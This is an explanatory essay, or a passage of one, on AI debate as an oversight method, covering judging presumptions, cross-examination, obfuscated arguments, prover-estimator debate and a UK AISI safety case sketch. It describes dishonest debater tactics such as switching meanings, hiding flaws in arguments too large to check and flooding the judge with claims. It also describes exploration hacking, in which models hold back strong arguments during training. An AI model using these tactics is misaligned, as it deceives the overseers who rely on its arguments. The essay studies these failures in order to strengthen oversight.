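Theorists have used the same presumption in formal protocols. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses one in which debater A claims that a randomised computer program outputs 1 at least two-thirds of the time. The debaters go through a run of the program one bit at a time. For each bit, A states a probability, and B either accepts it or stops the debate to dispute it. The judge checks only the disputed probability and rules for whichever debater is right about it. If B never disputes anything, A wins. A therefore doesn't have to prove any step that B accepts.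 Theorists are still changing such rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) introduces a protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case, while its predecessor's held only on average.

The forum user abramdemski (2020) asked, among other things, how much a human judge should infer from an opponent's silence in *How should AI debate be judged?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. abramdemski considered a convention from high-school debating, under which an unopposed claim counts as right and a refuted one counts as wrong unless someone refutes the refutation, but rejected it because it rewards whoever gets the last word.

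Christiano replied that the inference should depend on how much of the debate remains. If nobody challenges a statement while *N* further rounds are available, the judge should assume that its author could have defended it in a debate of *N* rounds. If no rounds remain, the judge should assume nothing and make a best guess. Christiano would have the judge accept a closing statement of "X, because Y and Z" only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. The presumption in favour of an unchallenged claim is therefore strong early in a long debate and gone by the end, so a debater gains little by saving an indefensible claim for the final round. Christiano said that exactly how much a judge can infer at each depth is an open research question.

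Concessions are harder to interpret. When a debate ended early because the debaters had conceded every objection, the team told the judge to assume that each conceded objection would probably have succeeded and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong, because debaters concede for tactical reasons. For example, suppose an honest debater would win 90% of the time after conceding a minor objection, but 80% of the time if that objection decided the whole debate. She should concede, even though the objection would probably fail, and the judge would then follow the instructions and treat it as probably valid. If her opponent has a 10% chance of winning, he should raise any objection that would succeed more than 10% of the time.

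### Pinning down an ambiguous claim

Narrowing a debate to one short claim made another kind of evasion easier. Debaters had too few characters to define their terms, so a dishonest debater could decide later what an earlier claim had meant. Suppose he argues that Y is true because X is true and X implies Y, but X has two meanings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If the honest debater challenges X, he adopts the first meaning, and if she challenges the inference, he adopts the second. The judge can't rule against a debater just for being ambiguous, because in 250 characters the honest debater will be ambiguous too.

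The problem came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase because more of the ice is under water, but the tub doesn't overflow because the air no longer takes up space below the waterline. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, a larger displacement would raise the water, but the displacement hasn't increased. The honest debater could try to explain this switch between meanings to the judge, but that didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly simple ideas.

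The team's solution was cross-examination. A debater can pick one of the opponent's statements and question a copy of the opponent from the moment the statement was written. Each question can be up to 200 characters long. The copy answers without knowing what has happened since, and the debater can show the exchange to the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up the judge's time only if a debater quotes it.

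In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask a copy of the dishonest debater whether "displacement" covers both the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, she attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water. If it says both, she attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking. If different copies give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction. The dishonest debater has to commit to a meaning before he knows which part of his argument she will attack.

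The dishonest debater might also refuse to answer, or reply that neither option is right. Barnes and colleagues hoped that the honest debater could then rephrase the question to meet this complaint and, if his opponent still avoided it, show the judge the exchange as evidence of evasion. They also thought that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on that claim later. This rule is milder than the one in OpenAI's earlier cat-or-dog game, where refusing to reveal a pixel counted as an admission, because the judge doesn't have to conclude that the claim is false. The team still thought that a mix of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

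In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what a limited judge can decide. Suppose the debate is about a computation of 2ⁿ steps whose memory at any moment is too large to write out. The dishonest debater claims a false result and describes the halfway state only vaguely, because a full description would let the honest debater see which half contained the error. He can then wait until she challenges one half and interpret his description so that this half comes out right. Cross-examination lets her ask a copy of him, as he was at the start of the debate, for any single bit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a complete record of the computation, which must contain a false step. She can narrow the debate to that step, and if he then gives a different value for some bit, she can quote the copy's answer to show that he has changed it.

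This raises the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in an exponential number of steps. The argument assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each can predict the other's answers. Barnes and colleagues justify the second assumption by making both debaters copies of one model.

Nobody can copy a person at an earlier moment, so the human debates needed substitutes. In one, the debaters backed up whenever a cross-examination answer surprised the questioner, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep backing up forever. The other used opposing teams of two. If Alice suspects that her opponent Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the later debate, Bob's partner answers the same question after seeing only the earlier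 part. Alice's partner then tries to guess which answer is whose, and a correct guess wins the debate. The researchers had not tested this version, and a commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues found a flaw in it. A random guess is right half the time, so any team with less than a 50% chance of persuading the judge should make the accusation, even without justification.

### Assuming that one debater is honest

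A contradiction is so damaging under these rules because the judge must assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that they have done either. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as true. The team thought that detecting a lie could be much easier for a judge than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

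In the debate about the mill, this assumption would lead to the wrong verdict. Bob gave two different dates for the last harvest, so he is not perfectly honest. The historian would have to conclude that Alice is, and accept her answer of 1896. But the mill closed in 1903, so Alice was wrong too. Catching one debater in a falsehood supports the other's answer only to the extent that the other is reliable.

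Barnes and colleagues accepted that the assumption might be false but argued that it could still produce honest debaters. If the judge prefers an honest debater more than half the time against any dishonest strategy, then no dishonest strategy is optimal, even though the judge may treat two dishonest debaters badly. The argument has some force for training, since developers care about how the debaters end up behaving, but it doesn't help someone like the historian, who has to rely on a verdict about two imperfect debaters.

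Even for training, rewarding only complete honesty is a problem, because debaters have to learn honest play gradually and such a judge gives them no reason to lie a little less. Barnes and colleagues raised this problem themselves and left it open. One commenter suggested that when both sides lie, the one who lies more will usually be caught first, which would give both a reason to lie less. The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points, because a debater caught lying will argue that the point doesn't matter.

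The argument also depends on training reaching optimal play, and the team suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates lose if they play different moves. The teammates can't coordinate in secret, so anything that helps them match each other also helps their opponents predict them. A cross-examined debater similarly has to be consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy.

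Honest debaters who make mistakes are also at risk. The rules let a debater ask the opponent's copies the same cross-examination question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. If an honest debater's copies independently misspeak 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten answers contains a slip, which the opponent can present as proof of a lie. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied, thinking it would help.

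According to abramdemski, judges would also train debaters badly if they ignored lies and simply chose the answer they found more probable. When both sides are still poor debaters, a lie by one of them is weak evidence about who is right, so a judge who goes by probability has little reason to reward the debater who caught it. But a rule that the first debater to state a falsehood loses rewards debaters for saying less, unless the rules also require them to support their claims. In abramdemski's example, the judge can add only two numbers at a time, and two AI systems disagree about the sum of a long list. One announces a total and refuses to break it down, since each extra statement is another chance to be caught. Christiano answered that under the norms he had proposed in his reply to the post, a debater who justifies an answer beats one who neither justifies their own nor challenges the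 opponent's justification.

### Changes to the rules in 2020

By August 2020, the team was confident enough to look for people who could beat the system. Barnes advertised for volunteers who were good at physics and deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes to rule on the final round. The team screened the judges for careful reading and critical reasoning, and required them to get at least one easy physics problem wrong so that the debate questions would be hard for them.

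In December, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, among other changes, they now had debaters argue over which of two answers to a question was better, rather than whether a claim was true. They made this change because some claims have no clear truth value, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. The new rule demands more of a critic, who has to defend an alternative and can't win just by casting doubt on the first answer.

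Another change dealt with arguments whose claims are all true but together mislead. Under the 2020 rules, each round also included the question of which answer was better, given everything the debaters had said in that round. An honest debater who found no false claim to attack could take the debate into that question and explain why the true claims didn't support the conclusion.

The team also required a debater who wanted another round to give up a small part of their score, and the debate ended if neither was willing. They had earlier tried choosing at random which debater would pick the next topic, but found that a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it was their turn, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Under the new rule, a debater has a reason to demand further proof only when the extra round seems worth more than the score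 they would give up.

Finally, the team changed how debaters won when their answers were probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the dishonest debater scores about 0.03 points more than the honest one when the claim is true and about 7.6 points less when it is false. On average, exaggerating therefore lowers the debater's score by about 0.12 points.

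Barnes and Christiano reported that these mechanisms addressed the problems they were designed for, but that dishonest debaters could still win with arguments too large for anyone to find the flaw in. They gave no accuracy figure to compare with the 90% target. The team also stopped making statistical comparisons early on, and tested mostly on themselves so they could change the rules quickly. Their work is good evidence about how debaters evade particular rules, but it doesn't measure how much any single rule improved the verdicts.

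### Leaving the norms to the judge

Researchers at New York University and the AI company Anthropic later took nearly the opposite approach in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two AI debaters are each assigned one of two possible answers, with no prescribed rounds, objections or recursion. The judge reads a single continuous transcript and evaluates the whole argument, with no instruction to focus on one deciding claim. In training, the judge learns which norms lead to accurate verdicts from questions whose answers the researchers know, while the debaters learn what persuades that judge. The researchers expected this to be less brittle than a fixed structure. The drawback is that some questions take a great deal of work to resolve, and others are perhaps impossible, because the judge can no longer settle a huge argument by examining one small part of it.

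They also let debates end undecided. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, wrote that the judge should stay at 50–50 if a debater hasn't given a fully satisfactory reason to believe their answer, even if that debater is clearer, more cooperative, and answers every point the other side made. Both debaters therefore bear a burden of persuasion, and neither wins because the other failed to meet it. Under the OpenAI rules, the judge always has to name a winner. Bowman accepted that many debates would go unresolved, as long as the resolved ones were right. He wanted an opponent as well as a high standard of proof, because a judge who only checks whether one side's argument looks complete would need almost infallible reasoning.

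The experiments in the Anthropic update tested only part of this plan. Earlier debaters had often failed to engage with each other, so the researchers had each debater write one opening statement without seeing the opponent's. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not. The debaters and the judge were versions of Anthropic's language model Claude 2, trained on 1,586 questions and tested on another 500. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions but shown only each question and its two answers stayed at about 67%.

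The trained judge had therefore learned something about evaluating arguments, but it can't have learned how to treat an unanswered claim, because neither debater had a chance to answer anything. The researchers did impose a burden of production on any debater who wanted to rely on the text. Software checked every quotation against the story, and the researchers instructed the judge to trust only those that matched, so a debater who made a harmless copying error lost the benefit of that quotation.

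Michael and colleagues used a similar free-form debate with human judges, who could question the debaters between rounds. They dropped Irving and colleagues' original proposal that a debater caught lying should lose automatically, partly because honest debaters make mistakes and partly because a judge can't always tell whether someone has lied. They asked judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. The judges still penalized obvious lies heavily, which suggests that people will adopt something like the OpenAI rule without instructions. This led some judges to vote for the wrong answer, including when a dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one had lied.

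Michael and colleagues suggested that future experiments let judges announce such norms at the start. A judge could warn the debaters that any lie or mistake would bring the maximum penalty, or require them to respond to every claim. Researchers could then test which sets of norms gave the most accurate verdicts for the least effort. The maximum penalty would probably put honest debaters at risk when they make a mistake, and the requirement to respond would probably use up their space when the opponent makes many claims.

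Michael and colleagues also suggested that, as a fallback, judges who don't yet know how good the debaters are could decide a debate only when one side has proved its answer, and conclude nothing from a failure to refute. This gives up much of the power of the original proposal, in which an argument that a strong opponent cannot refute counts as reliable even if the judge can't check it. They thought that as debaters improve and judges learn what to expect of them, judges could gradually start treating unrefuted claims as proved.

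## Who should lose when an argument is too large to check?

Recursion lets a judge decide a huge argument by examining one small part of it, but only if the honest debater knows which part to attack. In the physics debates of 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could build "obfuscated arguments", which contain a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater is sure that such an argument fails somewhere but can't say where, so the judge needs a rule about who loses.

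### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, reports the result of the test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. He chooses X so that neither claim looks more doubtful than the other.

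The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, because her own proof is good, but she can't reliably tell which. If she could, she could keep narrowing the range until she had factored the number. Her opponent can make the same objection to her proof, saying that it must contain a bad step even though he can't find it. Any step of her proof that the judge checks will be correct, but his claim about any small range the judge checks will almost certainly be correct too, since almost no small range contains a factor.

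Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that checking her proof is much easier than factoring, so a failure to find a mistake in it is stronger evidence that it is correct. The honest and dishonest physics arguments had no such obvious difference. As far as the team could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, and honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step.

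They gave a method for formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems 50% likely, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, only the second assertion is false. Either way, exactly one assertion is false, and the honest debater can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. The dishonest debater can split each assertion again in a similar way, using new statements that seem 50% likely. After ten rounds of splitting, he has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

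A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. An expert who has solved many similar problems may feel from that experience that an approach makes a problem messy, but she can't easily turn the experience into steps for a judge to check.

### Why neither presumption works

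Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps and one is false. The critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only guess which step is false. If the argument stands unless the critic refutes it, a critic who can challenge only one step has a 1% chance of picking the false one and a 99% chance of losing to a flawed argument. A system trained under this rule would learn to write such arguments.

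Christiano's rule, which ties the presumption for an unchallenged claim to the number of rounds left, doesn't solve this problem. A debater who makes an obfuscated argument could probably defend whichever step the critic picked, because that step is probably true.

Under the reverse presumption, an argument fails unless the judge is convinced that all of it is right. Suppose an honest debater presents 100 correct steps, and the judge, who can't confirm them, considers each one 99% likely to be right, independently of the others. The judge then puts the probability that all 100 are right at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and rejects a sound argument. For the argument to reach a threshold of 75%, the judge would have to consider each step about 99.7% likely to be right.

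Spot checks raise a judge's confidence slowly. Suppose the judge thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false step. If one randomly chosen step turns out to be correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to about 50.3%. To reach 75%, the judge has to check 67 steps and find them all correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that many steps would have to be wrong before the conclusion was.

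They thought many important decisions fit neither case. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check and become equally confident in.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, in language the judge can understand. Each could then search the other's text for contradictions and unsupported statements. One of the researchers replied that this works only when the argument is short enough to write out. Writing everything out limits debate to a complexity class called MA, which contains problems whose written proofs a computer can check in a reasonable number of steps, with the help of random choices. Researchers had hoped debate could handle the broader class PSPACE, or even NEXP.

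*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proves that in debates of this kind, an honest debater can solve a problem that takes *T* steps, and win the debate, in a number of steps roughly proportional to *T* log *T*. That is the first efficiency in the title, and the second is that the number of human judgements stays fixed however large *T* is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, whereas the 2018 theorem required unlimited power for the honest side too.

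"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but having experts read every draft during training would be far too expensive. With doubly-efficient debate, the debaters would examine the whole contract and a human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

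In the 100-step argument, the proposer would have to write every step in a form the judge could check. The critic would go through all 100 and find the false one, and the judge would look only at that step. The judge could then safely let an unrefuted argument stand, because a competent critic would have found any flaw. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example couldn't produce such an argument, because he would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

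This rule places a very heavy burden of production on the proposer. In a later paper, Brown-Cohen and Irving compared it to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of a program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The rule also loses the main advantage of recursion, because the proposer has to write out every branch of the argument. And it assumes that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements, although those judgements may vary at random.

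*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) goes further and studies protocols that put the whole burden on the prover. They have a single prover and no opponent, and are for computations that also rely on human judgement.

### Making the critic put numbers on its doubts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to bring recursion back without letting obfuscated arguments win. The proposer, Alice, is called the prover, and the critic, Bob, is the estimator. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only states how likely each part of the argument is to be right, and Alice has to show that his numbers are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

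1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true. Together, his numbers imply a probability for the current claim.
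4. If the implied probability differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference multiplied by a weight for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the claim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that verdict.

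The game is zero-sum between Alice and Bob. The weights increase each round and reach 1 in the last, so Bob loses more for an error exposed late than for the same error exposed early.

How fast the weights must grow depends on how sensitive the argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε. Suppose ten subclaims are all true and the main claim needs every one of them. Bob could claim that exactly one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. The main claim's probability then falls from 1 to 0, so an error of 0.1 in each subclaim causes an error of 1 in the main claim, and ρ is 10. If any five subclaims were enough, the main claim would fail only if at least six were false. When each is 90% likely to be true, the chance of that is at most one in six, so ρ is about 1.7.

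The weights increase by a factor of ρ each round. Suppose that ρ is 2 and there are three rounds, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and that the initial reward is at most 1/8. Alice gives the right answer. If Bob admits that she is right, she gets 1/8, or 0.125, and nothing more. If he instead gives her answer a probability of only 20%, her initial reward averages 0.025. She says that his figure is too low, and he has two options:

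- He can tell the truth about the subclaims. His numbers then imply 100% instead of 20%, and Alice gains 0.8 × 1/4, or 0.2.
- He can keep his numbers consistent by doubting the subclaims too. Because the argument is 2-stable, he must be wrong by at least 0.4 about one of them, and Alice picks it. If he does the same again, he must be wrong by at least 0.2 about a claim in the last round. The judge then rules against him, and Alice gains at least 0.2 × 1.

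Either way Alice ends up with at least 0.225, so Bob would have lost less by being honest.

In the obfuscated argument, by contrast, Bob knows that one of the 100 steps is false but not which. He therefore gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99%. These numbers are consistent as long as he can say that exactly one step is false, which is why his probabilities for later steps are allowed to depend on earlier ones. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the flaw, even though Bob hasn't found it.

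### What the theorem proves and who has the burden

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this game can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* levels of subclaims, however powerful the estimator is, if she has a ρ-stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. They also prove that for every prover there is an estimator, needing not much more computation than she does, who can limit her average reward to 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This second result doesn't require stability.

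Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, provided Bob has learned to respond well to whatever she does. If the protocol allows a 1% tolerance for imperfect play and failures of the assumptions, she will be right on more than 95% of questions. Developers could also use her average reward to check whether training had succeeded.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the subclaims' conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

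The burden of persuasion falls on the prover. In the earlier recursive debates, the critic lost if nobody could locate the flaw. In this protocol the prover fails instead, because she can't show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that this will also defeat some true arguments, when every argument the prover can find is unstable. They say the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so it errs towards rejecting both. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong step can ruin them. The researchers suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and keeping this kind of debate for looser ones.

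But the estimator can't win just by doubting everything. If he gives 50% to a subclaim that is plainly true, the prover can select it and gain by the amount he underestimated it. This improves on rules that let a critic hold up an answer by asking questions without risking a penalty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the prover to a programmer who submits a large code change. A reviewer often can't find the bug but can guess which parts are likely to have one and ask for tests. The programmer then has to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if the reviewer has some doubt about each test. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about the protocol, describes the opposite case, where someone puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are.

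Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If an ordinary recursive debate has five rounds with ten subclaims each, and the critic chooses at random, finding a single hidden flaw takes an average of 100,000 debates. With ρ = 2, a useful training signal takes on the order of 2⁵, or 32, debates. But when an argument depends on all ten subclaims, ρ is 10 and this advantage disappears.

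The second result has practical limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It also proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody could do without already having those answers. The bound on the estimator's size also grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so Alice would have to present a 100-step argument a few subclaims at a time.

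### Objections from the forum discussion

In a comment on the forum post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original problem was telling honest arguments from dishonest ones when both are long and fragile. Anyone can avoid accepting bad arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes also wrote that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 report.

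Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case discussed below, thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem, because it limits the failures to true arguments that don't win. Both positions seem reasonable. Prover-estimator debate does more than ignore suspicious arguments, because it can accept a very large argument if it is stable. How much more it does depends on how often there is a stable argument for the truth, which the theorem doesn't address.

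Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist whenever the basic claims have enough independent support. But Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge can tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. Prakken's two-witness example raises the same difficulty.

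Pfau proposed a way to test how often stable arguments are available. Two debaters see a textbook's proof of theorem X and argue about whether it uses theorem Y, while the judge sees no proof. The dishonest debater can invent a different proof that is also valid, so the honest debater has to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in that setting.

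Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the 100-step argument, the prover could plant a false step, pick that step herself, say that Bob's 99% is too high, and gain 0.99 when the judge agrees. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails.

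Charlie Steiner raised the case of a judge with a consistent bias, such as one who always finds gloomy claims improbable. The prover could steer the debate towards such claims. The estimator would then lose either by contradicting the judge or by predicting the judge's answers and so contradicting itself. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem, but pointed out that biased judgements would give wrong answers even if someone could examine every branch of the argument. Rules about which debater bears the burden of proof cannot correct the judge's bias by themselves.

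### An attempt to train the two roles

Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator in *When Debate Fails*, a paper presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The prover argued for an answer, the estimator gave probabilities for the prover's subclaims, and larger language models stood in for the human judge at the end. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts.

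Training updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could adapt to the prover as the theory requires. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't become consistently more reliable. The small prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. With the larger models, the reward stayed near zero.

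A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and its next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had the original text. Guan and Hou list four assumptions that failed: the estimator gives reliable probabilities, the prover makes stable arguments, each side responds well to the other, and the stand-in judge gives accurate verdicts.

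Their evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, rather than from the use of small models. Debates can't test the incentives if the prover can't write relevant subclaims, and they list small models, shallow debates and a lack of direct training in breaking down claims among their own limitations. They also trained the estimator to match the stand-in judge's verdicts, whereas in the theory its reward is the negative of the prover's. None of their debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The experiment shows that the theorem's conditions don't arise automatically when small models are trained in this way, but not whether obfuscated arguments would lose if those conditions held.

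### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), sketched one in 2025 for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debate and keep training it while it worked. Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind, before the paper on that method came out.

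The safety case compares debate to a procedure too large to carry out, in which someone expands every possible argument and counterargument and a simulated human judge assesses each line to its end. Debate is supposed to get the same answers by following a single line. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to this, because a debate might miss a hidden flaw that the full procedure would expose. The safety case therefore needs a proof that debate closely matches the full procedure, even with debaters of realistic ability. The prover-estimator theorem is a substantial step towards such a proof, but only for stable arguments.

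Buhl and colleagues also need evidence that small changes in probabilities won't alter the result of the full procedure. They weren't sure how to support this claim and left the evidence for it blank. They suggest researchers might find a way to convert unstable arguments into stable ones, or design a protocol that aims for honesty rather than accuracy and doesn't need stability.

They regard instability as a threat to usefulness rather than safety because, they say, the protocol gives no answer when an argument is unstable. That is fair when someone is using the verdict to decide a question. In training, however, the prover receives only a number. A low reward doesn't show whether the argument was false or was true but unstable, so the prover may learn to avoid questions or answers that it can't defend in a stable way.

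Another gap is that prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination. A prover could therefore exploit ambiguity by changing a word's meaning between subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last claim wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues hope someone will combine the two methods.

The sketch also depends on the debaters trying to win. A model might engage in what researchers call exploration hacking, avoiding some strong counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them. A critic's failure to object would then be no evidence that the argument is sound. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee that the models aren't passing up large rewards in this way, but say they don't yet know how to get one.

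Commenters on the version UK AISI posted to a forum doubted that such a guarantee was achievable. One argued that it would be nearly as hard as the whole problem of aligning an AI system, because it amounts to making the system reveal anything it knows that people could verify. The commenter added that even debaters who were trying might miss important arguments, since the tree of possible arguments can be arbitrarily large. More training would probably keep improving them, so developers wouldn't know when they had become good enough for their silence to count as evidence.

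Another commenter expected two superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the judge instead of explaining difficult truths. One author was also unsure, but thought recursive debate made honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many other claims. This holds only if the opponent can find the inconsistency or, as in prover-estimator debate, win without finding it.

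## Can a debater win by saying more than the other can answer?

In a debate without recursion, a debater can hide a weak claim among many others. Making a claim usually takes fewer words than answering it, so a debater can make more claims than the opponent can answer or the judge can check. This tactic is called flooding. Whether it wins depends on what the judge concludes from the unanswered claims.

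### Forty assertions against ten answers

Suppose Alice and Bob are again arguing about when the village mill closed, and each may write 600 words. If a bare assertion takes 15 words and an answer takes 60, because it has to explain what is wrong, Alice can fill her space with 40 assertions supporting 1896. Bob can answer only ten of them, which leaves 30 unanswered and no room for him to argue for 1903.

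The judge could respond with any of the rules below. Where claims need support, the support adds 45 words to each.

| Rule | Claims Alice can make | Claims Bob can answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dropped claim counts as conceded | 40 | 10 | Alice gains 30 claims by default |
| Only a supported claim counts | 10 | 10 | Bob can answer everything |
| One claim, chosen by Bob, decides the debate | 40 | 1 | Alice has to defend her weakest claim |

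If dropped claims count as conceded, Bob can ignore the trivial ones, but he can answer all the claims that matter only if there are no more than ten among the 40. He may do better to make 40 assertions of his own, which would leave the judge with 80 claims to weigh and no answers to any of them.

If Alice must support each claim, making a claim takes as many words as answering one, so she can no longer make more claims than Bob can answer. But if Bob must also rebut the support, and each answer therefore takes 90 words, he can answer only six of the ten claims. The rule also depends on the judge being able to tell real evidence from invented evidence, since Alice could fill the 45 words of support with either.

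Researchers have put similar rules into debaters' prompts. The prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) includes a warning that debaters will lose points for using unverified evidence, repeating arguments or citing the same verified evidence in every round. The prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) requires an explicit reason for every argument and includes a warning that new arguments that ignore the opponent's points will be penalized. It also ranks specific statistics and named examples as the strongest evidence, so a judge who can't look these up might prefer a false claim with precise details to a true but vague one.

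When one claim decides the debate, each extra claim Alice makes adds to her risk of losing. Suppose each of her claims has a 95% chance of being defensible, independently of the others, and Bob can spot any that isn't. Her chance of surviving his challenge is 95% with one claim, about 60% with ten and about 13% with 40. But if Bob can't tell which claim is false, he has to guess, and he would find one false claim among 40 only 2.5% of the time. An honest debater can also lose under this rule because of a mistake that has nothing to do with the answer.

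### What silence proves

Treating silence as a concession makes sense if debaters usually answer the objections they can answer. Suppose that, when debaters have plenty of room, a valid objection goes unanswered 90% of the time and an invalid one 30% of the time. Silence then multiplies the odds that an objection is valid by

P(silence | valid) / P(silence | invalid) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3.

If the judge thought at first that the objection was as likely to be valid as not, its probability rises from 50% to 75%.

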